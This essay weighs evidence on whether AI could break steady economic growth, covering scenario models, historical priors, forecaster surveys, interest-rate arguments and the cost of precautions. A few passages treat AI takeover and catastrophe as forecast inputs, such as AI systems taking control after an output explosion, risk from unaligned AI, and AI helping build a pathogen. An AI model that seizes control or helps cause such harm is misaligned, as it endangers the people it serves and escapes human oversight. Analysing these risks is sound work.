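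These results are relevant to the feedback loop because AI companies' own research depends heavily on software. A company could write code several times faster and still wait for computers to finish experiments, or for researchers to decide which results to trust. Claims about the share of research that AI performs or leads call for the same caution. If AI led a quarter of the work and people needed just as long for the rest, the whole project would finish at most a quarter sooner, so the pace would be at most about a third faster. Showing that AI research was feeding back on itself would require evidence that each improvement made the next arrive sooner, after allowing for the extra money and chips spent on it.

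### Economic scenarios to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to connect tasks of this kind to national output. Its publisher, the Anthropic Institute, has a parent company that develops the AI system Claude and has a commercial interest in how people see AI's prospects. The authors used Claude as a research and writing assistant and state that the views are their own. Their equations and assumptions are public, so readers can test other values. Because Charles Jones is a co-author, the paper is also a useful check on what his weak-links argument rules out.

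The model divides American workers into those in cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work, and everyone else. Cognitive jobs make up about 62% of employment, and AI affects only these. It sets σ at 0.5. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for them, how much it saves, and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one. To a first approximation, the gain in productivity is:

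labour's share of income × tasks affected × use of AI on them × saving per use

In the middle scenario, the productivity gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3% by 2030. This uses Acemoglu's method with larger inputs. Output rises more than productivity because firms also buy more equipment.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all labour tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
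| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario shows Baumol's effect in wages. Compared with a world without AI, pay falls by 11.5% in cognitive jobs and rises by about 34% in other jobs, where people have become the scarce input. Total labour income hardly changes, and nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital.

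Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They chose the inputs for 2030, so the 15.4% follows from their assumptions and does not show that such growth is likely. It does show that an economist can accept weak links, leave all physical work to people, and still get growth far above anything the United States has had in peacetime. If growth continued at that rate for about three more years, American output would be twice what it would have been without AI. At the middle scenario's rate, this would take until the late 2040s.

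These paths are still too close together to distinguish in productivity figures. With the values that Korinek and colleagues use for mid-2026, the formula implies that AI had raised American productivity by only 0.3% or 0.4% in total, which is too little to pick out from the ordinary movements and revisions of the statistics. The researchers describe the effects on the labour market so far as muted, and almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Ordinary growth in 2026, or even a good quarter or two, would therefore be weak evidence about whether growth will accelerate later.

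In the extreme scenario, GDP depends heavily on the supply of machines. The authors assume that investors respond fairly readily when the return on capital rises, which puts GDP 32% above its old path in 2030. If investors responded only a third as strongly, as they might if chips or power stations were hard to build, the figure would be 21%. With unlimited capital at an unchanged return, it would be 43%.

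The model leaves out robots, which could relieve the shortage of physical work, and disasters, which could end growth. It also includes very little of the ideas feedback loop. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, partly because a larger research budget takes decades to have its full effect. The scenarios also fix AI's progress in advance, so better ideas do not make AI more capable. Korinek and colleagues say that this prevents the explosive growth other models produce, and that their estimate of the research effect is probably too low.

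## How probable is a sharp break?

Estimates of the probability of a table-flip run from about 1% to more than half, and much of that spread comes from choices forecasters make before they look at any evidence about AI. They either count how often growth has changed course before, or estimate the chance of each step towards a break and multiply those chances. Nobody can calculate the probability from many past cases, as an insurer does for house fires, because we have only one world to observe.

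### Counting past changes

If the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution both count as changes of growth regime, there have been two in roughly 10,000 years, or one per 5,000 years. If such changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 75 years is:

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^75 ≈ 1.5%

A second calculation looks only at the 200 years since modern growth began. It uses the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of a break, and starts by assuming that every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n years without a break, the chance of at least one in the next m years is:

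m / (n + m + 1) = 75 / 276 ≈ 27%

The arithmetic is correct in both calculations, but the second answer is 18 times the first because they use different reference classes, meaning the sets of cases treated as comparable to the future. The first uses the whole period since farming began, which assumes that a year in the Bronze Age is as informative as a year in the 20th century. The second leaves out everything before about 1820, so it has no record of how rare such changes are.

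Laplace's rule also starts from an odd assumption. In 1820, before there was any evidence, it would have given a 99% chance that modern growth would break within 75 years. A more general version of the rule allows other starting assumptions. If the chance of a break in the first year is 1 in X, then after n years without a break, the chance of one in the next m years is m / (X + n + m − 1). Laplace's version sets X to 2.

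| Assumed chance of a break in the first year | Chance of a break in the next 75 years, after 200 without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% |
| 1 in 300 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.4% |

The two methods agree when the starting chance equals the long-run historical rate. Two centuries of steady growth hardly change the bottom row, because someone who expected to wait thousands of years for a break learns little from 200 years without one.

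The estimate depends as much on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of world output. Output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BC, so two changes amount to one for every seven or eight doublings. At 3% growth, the next 75 years would bring about three more doublings, so the same two events that gave a 1.5% chance of a change now give about a third. If ideas and resources drive such changes, there is reason to prefer doublings, but two events can't show which measure is right. Neither change met the ten-year test for a table-flip, so these figures estimate the chance that a new regime starts, not how fast it would arrive.

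Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field and that it has not yet produced AGI. Laplace's rule would give that person a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this figure because it starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. After comparing AGI with other technologies that scientists set out to build, and with inventions that changed the nature of work, he prefers a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

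If the first try has a 1 in 300 chance of producing AGI, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% when each calendar year counts as a try. It is 8% when tries are measured by researchers' work and 15% when they are measured by increases in computing power, because both were growing much faster than the number of years. Davidson combined the three estimates, gave an initial 10% chance to AGI being impossible, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he finds plausible give 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

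By design, these numbers exclude what AI systems can do, so they are starting points, not final forecasts. They are still useful against the common argument that decades of failure show AGI is far away. In Davidson's framework, putting the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% requires having believed, before research began, that the task would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Multiplying the steps

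The second method starts from the mechanism. For explosive growth this century, developers would have to build AI that can do nearly all human work, and the economy would then have to grow by 30% a year:

chance of explosive growth = chance of such AI in time × chance of explosive growth given such AI

In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) put the first probability above 30% and the second above one third, so their product is above 10%. He also gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling only every 50 years or so, which is growth of about 1.4% a year.

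The inputs below are invented for illustration. They show how people can reach low answers for opposite reasons.

| Illustrative view | AI that can do nearly all work by 2100 | 30% growth, given such AI | Explosive growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the technology | 15% | 50% | about 8% |
| Doubts the economics | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| In between | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Expects both | 90% | 60% | 54% |

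People who hold the first two views would change their estimates in response to different news. If someone built a machine that could do any job, a person with the first view would immediately raise their probability of a sharp break to 50%, while a person with the second would raise it only to 5%.

The second number depends on how much bottlenecks would limit growth. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that a bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, though he said he had spent little time on the question. Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, is more doubtful about a sharp break. He thinks AI could reach a level that would have astonished earlier generations and still leave the world recognisable, because the change never comes faster than people can adapt.

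This calculation is valid only if the probability of transformative AI refers to what AI can do, rather than to its economic effects. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, but she defined it as AI that drives world growth of about 20% to 30% a year. Multiplying her 80% by one third would count the economic doubts twice, because her definition already requires the growth. If the 80% referred only to AI's abilities, the multiplication would be right and would give about 27%.

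A table-flip also requires less than 30% annual growth. A little over 10% a year for a decade would be enough, so a table-flip must be at least as likely as several years of explosive growth. In the "in between" case, if the chance of an upward break given such AI is 40% instead of 25%, the overall chance of an upward break is 24%.

### Adding collapse without counting AI twice

A total for both directions has to include collapse, and it is easy to count AI twice. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10%. The 24% already includes the catastrophes in which AI systems take control during or after an explosion of output, so the total should add only those in which AI does ruinous damage without such an explosion.

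Say that 6 of the 10 percentage points overlap with the explosion and 4 do not. The chance of a break caused by AI, up or down, is then 28%. Suppose the chance of a collapse from nuclear war, pandemics and other causes is 5%, and that it is independent of what happens with AI. The total is:

1 − (1 − 0.28) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 32%

Simply adding 24%, 10% and 5% would give 39%. Treating the three risks as independent is also a simplification. AI could help someone make a pathogen, which should be counted under either AI or pathogens but not both, and a nuclear war in the next few years could delay AI by decades.

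The 32% combines futures that share almost nothing except a break from steady growth. In some, people are far richer than ever before, and in others nearly everyone is dead. The combined figure helps in judging whether steady growth is a safe assumption, but it is little help in deciding what to do, because that requires a separate probability for each kind of future.

### What forecasters have estimated

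Hardly any published forecasts estimate the probability of a table-flip. Most are about the arrival of some kind of AI, the death of a large share of humanity, or average growth.

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky put the chance that AI would automate the work behind scientific and technological progress at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If that happened, he thought it at least 50% likely that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If humans did lose that role, he thought it at least 50% likely that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilization across the galaxy. Multiplying two thirds by 50% twice gives about 17%, near the bottom of the 15% to 30% chance he gave that this is the most important century.

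Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 6. Unaligned AI accounted for 1 in 10, engineered pandemics for 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change for 1 in 1,000 each. The low figure for nuclear war reflects his definition, since a war that halved world output for fifty years would not count if civilization eventually recovered. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he gave no new odds.

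The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, compared the forecasts of specialists in these risks with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The median specialist gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9%. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. Participants spent months trading arguments, but the two groups' estimates barely converged.

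Disagreement about AI accounts for most of that gap. The specialists gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, and the superforecasters gave about 2%. Subtracting medians is a rough method, but it leaves 7% or 8% for all other causes in both groups. The two groups therefore disagree far less about wars and plagues than about AI. The death of a tenth of humanity might not halve world output, so the probability of a downward table-flip from causes other than AI is probably lower.

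*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the American economy. They also asked for forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress by 2030, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks, completing years of research in days or months, and running robots that can work in any home or factory. The table gives median forecasts of yearly GDP growth for 2045–2049.

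| Group | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid | Median low and high forecasts in the rapid case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The economists gave an average chance of 14% to the rapid scenario, in which AI could do nearly everything. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full range of beliefs about growth in that scenario, the 90th percentile for the late 2040s was 8.4% a year. An upward table-flip in the United States would need almost 10% a year for a decade, so the chance of such growth in those years was less than one in ten, even in the rapid scenario. Since that scenario has only a 14% chance, it adds less than 1.5% to the overall chance. This estimate leaves out explosions that come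 before or after those years, or that begin with slower AI progress.

Karger and colleagues found in a survey that disagreement about the economic effects of highly capable AI explained more of the spread in long-run forecasts than disagreement about how quickly AI would improve. This contradicts an earlier view that the two camps accept the same economics and disagree only about AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the survey, reports that some economists doubt a developed country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Respondents with the highest forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh every obstacle.

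Growth of 3.5% is surprisingly low if machines outperform people at most work for the same money. The economists may have good reasons for this forecast, since they read in the survey that regulation and slow adoption could delay the use of such systems. They may also have stayed close to familiar numbers because the scenario was so unusual. The survey can't separate these explanations, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed it. The earlier survey by Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus has the same weakness to a greater degree. Every expert thought average growth per person to 2100 was at least 90% likely to stay below 5%, but Davidson points out that nobody asked them about explosive growth or mentioned AI, and that on average they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

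Forecasts of AI itself are much bolder. A separate panel of experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If it arrives by then, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The survey defines AGI as AI that does better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was October 2032 for the first general AI system, defined by a particular set of tests. The AI Futures Project treated 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI when it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, although its researchers' medians were somewhat later. By the end of that year, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median to about 2030.

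| Forecast | Date | Event | Horizon | Estimate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 6 | Older; partly revised in 2024 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | AI that automates science and technology | 2060; 2100 | about 50%; about two thirds | Older |
| Davidson | 2021 | World growth of 30% a year | 2100 | at least 10% | Older |
| Persuasion Tournament, specialists | 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 20% | Older |
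| Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 9% | Older |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | AGI | Open | most likely year 2027; medians later | Older; since revised |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | 2025–26 | US GDP growth | 2045–2049 | median 2.5% a year | Recent |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2026 | AGI | 2100 | 80%; median year 2050 if it arrives | Recent |
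| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | Open | median October 2032 | Recent |

### How early forecasts have fared

Forecasts of AI have missed in both directions. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Karnofsky draws on a review of such predictions, which found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly for narrow commercial programs. He concludes that the record contains one period of serious overconfidence rather than repeated false alarms. That period is still a good reason to distrust forecasts that give confident dates.

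Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating the pace of AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. In a survey of AI researchers that Karger and colleagues cite, the median date for AI that outperforms people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in the same survey a year earlier.

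The wording of a question can greatly change forecasts about AI. Davidson reports that in a survey published in 2017, AI researchers gave on average either a 30% or a 60% chance that AI would be capable of full automation by 2080, depending on how the question was asked.

These misses count against anyone who relies on slow AI progress to rule out a break. They count much less against economists who expect little growth even from fast progress, because growth has stayed ordinary while AI has passed one test after another. Forecasts of explosive growth by 2100 can't be scored for decades. Karger and colleagues also asked for growth forecasts for 2030, so their survey will provide one of the first fair comparisons.

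### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so they have reason to take a likely break seriously. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors' behaviour shows they don't expect one soon, an argument they developed in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be far richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. Either belief should push up the real interest rate (the rate after inflation).

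A standard formula from finance, in simplified form, is:

r = ρ + γg + h

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected consumption growth, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and h is zero, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected 30% growth, it would be 31%. A 10% yearly chance of extinction with 2% growth would make it 13%.

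Real rates have been nowhere near that. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was around −0.5% at the end of 2021 and about 2.5% for much of 2025. Chow and colleagues concluded from the low rates of their time that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating it.

The argument is powerful against near-certainty but weak against modest probabilities. Take the same values and suppose there is some chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% in twenty years' time and stay there for a decade. The formula then has to average over the two futures, which gives these rates on a 30-year bond:

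| Chance of the explosion | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

If growth explodes, people will be so rich that the repayment on a thirty-year bond will be worth almost nothing to them. A 10% chance of explosive growth therefore takes only about a tenth off the bond's price, because the repayment keeps its full value in the other 90% of cases. Spread over thirty years, that adds about a third of a percentage point to the bond's annual yield. A 10% chance of extinction would have almost the same effect. Ordinary movements in interest rates would hide a change of that size.

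Interest rates depend on much besides the chance of a break, as their recent rise shows. If nothing else affected them, an increase of three percentage points would mean that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of a break within thirty years from zero to about 60%. Inflation, central banks and government borrowing explain the rise far better. A chance of stagnation would also lower rates, because people save more when they expect to be poorer than they had hoped, and this could offset the effect of a chance of explosive growth.

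Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes the direction of the effect. How growth affects saving depends on the kind of growth. An extra dollar matters less later if growth brings more of the goods people already buy, but it might matter more, and people would save for it, if growth brings something nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life. Expecting disaster could also have an ambiguous effect, because someone who thinks it likely might still plan for the futures in which everyone survives.

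*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds that interest rates would rise even more before any explosion begins than the simple formula implies. In its model, income shifts from workers to AI, and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. One-year rates then reach 10% to 16%, instead of about 3%. Since actual rates have been far lower, few savers can be behaving as the model describes.

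Investors who see a mispricing also have limited reason to correct it. A bet on doom pays nothing after doom, and a bet on thirty-year bonds can lose money for twenty years before it becomes profitable. Bond prices are a fair reason to doubt anyone who claims that most informed people expect an imminent explosion in growth, but they can't show whether the chance of one by mid-century is 2% or 15%.

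### Who has the burden of proof?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the claim rests on assumptions its defenders have not supported well enough. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives the time as years or months at most, and appeals to the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Thorstad's reasons for doubt include that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady improvements in performance.

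Karnofsky rejects a high burden of proof because steady growth is unusual over the longer run of history. He suggests that the lack of acceleration over roughly the last 200 years could be a "blip". But he accepts part of the objection and says the absence of any visible speed-up makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

He also examines the claim that any particular century is very unlikely to be the most important one. Counting all the centuries humans have lived through, and as many again in the future, gives a prior chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. He argues that the early centuries of a technological civilization are far more likely than most to be the most important, which puts his prior at about 1 in 1,000. He says this is still roughly a hundred times lower than his final estimate, so he needs evidence about the present to justify the difference.

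Bayes' rule shows how much evidence that takes. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a break is coming than if it isn't. Raising the probability from the long historical count's 1.5% to 20% takes a ratio of about 16. A positive result from a medical test that is right 95% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, has a ratio of 19. A ratio of 16 is high for an argument about the future, though evidence that strong is common in everyday life.

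AI systems that do paid intellectual work are more probable in a world heading for a sharp break than in one that isn't. But they would also exist if AI turned out like electricity, so they are less than 16 times more probable. Suppose they are 5 times more probable. Someone who started with a 1.5% chance of a break would then raise it to 7%, and someone who started with 13%, the middle of the table of first-year chances, would raise it to 43%. Two people who agree on how strongly AI points to a break can therefore still differ by a factor of six.

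Thorstad has the better case on whether intelligence could explode within months. That is a specific and extreme claim, and nobody has measured anything close to it. But an upward table-flip this century doesn't require such an explosion. Large numbers of AI workers with ordinary human abilities might be enough, and the break could come at any time in the next 75 years. This weaker claim still needs evidence, but much less of it. Very low probabilities need strong evidence too. Someone who gives a break less than a 1% chance has to be nearly certain that AI won't replace most labour this century, or that bottlenecks would prevent a break if it did. The evidence doesn't justify near-certainty about either.

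### How probable before it is worth preparing?

Governments already spend heavily on unlikely disasters. For decades, the Netherlands designed the sea defences of its most populous provinces for a storm surge expected once in 10,000 years. The chance of such a surge in any 75-year period is about 0.75%, half the lowest precedent estimate above.

Whether preparation is worthwhile depends on three things besides its cost: the chance of the event, the size of the loss, and the share of the danger that preparation removes. The test is:

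chance × loss × share of the danger removed > cost

Suppose a collapse would halve a $100 trillion world economy for 35 years. The loss would be $1,750 trillion, not counting growth or interest. A programme that costs $10 billion a year for 75 years would cost $750 billion in total.

| Chance of collapse in 75 years | Share of the danger the programme must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
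| 1% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 43% |

A 1% chance of a break is more than enough to justify a measure that works even modestly, but a measure that does nothing isn't worth funding even if the chance is 10%. Discounting distant losses would raise the chance needed to justify a measure, while counting the deaths would lower it. Whether the true figure is 5% or 20% therefore usually makes no difference to the case for cheap precautions such as monitoring for new diseases, food reserves, or independent tests of AI systems. The difference would matter if the money could do more good elsewhere, which depends on the alternatives as much as on the break.

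More expensive measures must reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile. If slowing AI for safety's sake cost the world 1% of its output, or $1 trillion a year, then to break even it would have to reduce the risk a hundred times as much as the $10 billion programme must. At that price, whether a slowdown is worthwhile can depend on whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 10%, and on how likely the slowdown is to make anyone safer.

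An upward break requires different preparation, because the danger lies in who gains and who loses control. Governments can write some policies in advance that take effect only if the break comes, such as unemployment benefits that expand when automation destroys enough jobs. Such a law costs little if growth stays at 2%. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth to stay near normal, yet 72% supported retraining for workers displaced by automation, with credits of up to $25,000 a year, and 62% supported more generous unemployment insurance. They gave the retraining plan only a 10% chance of becoming policy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.
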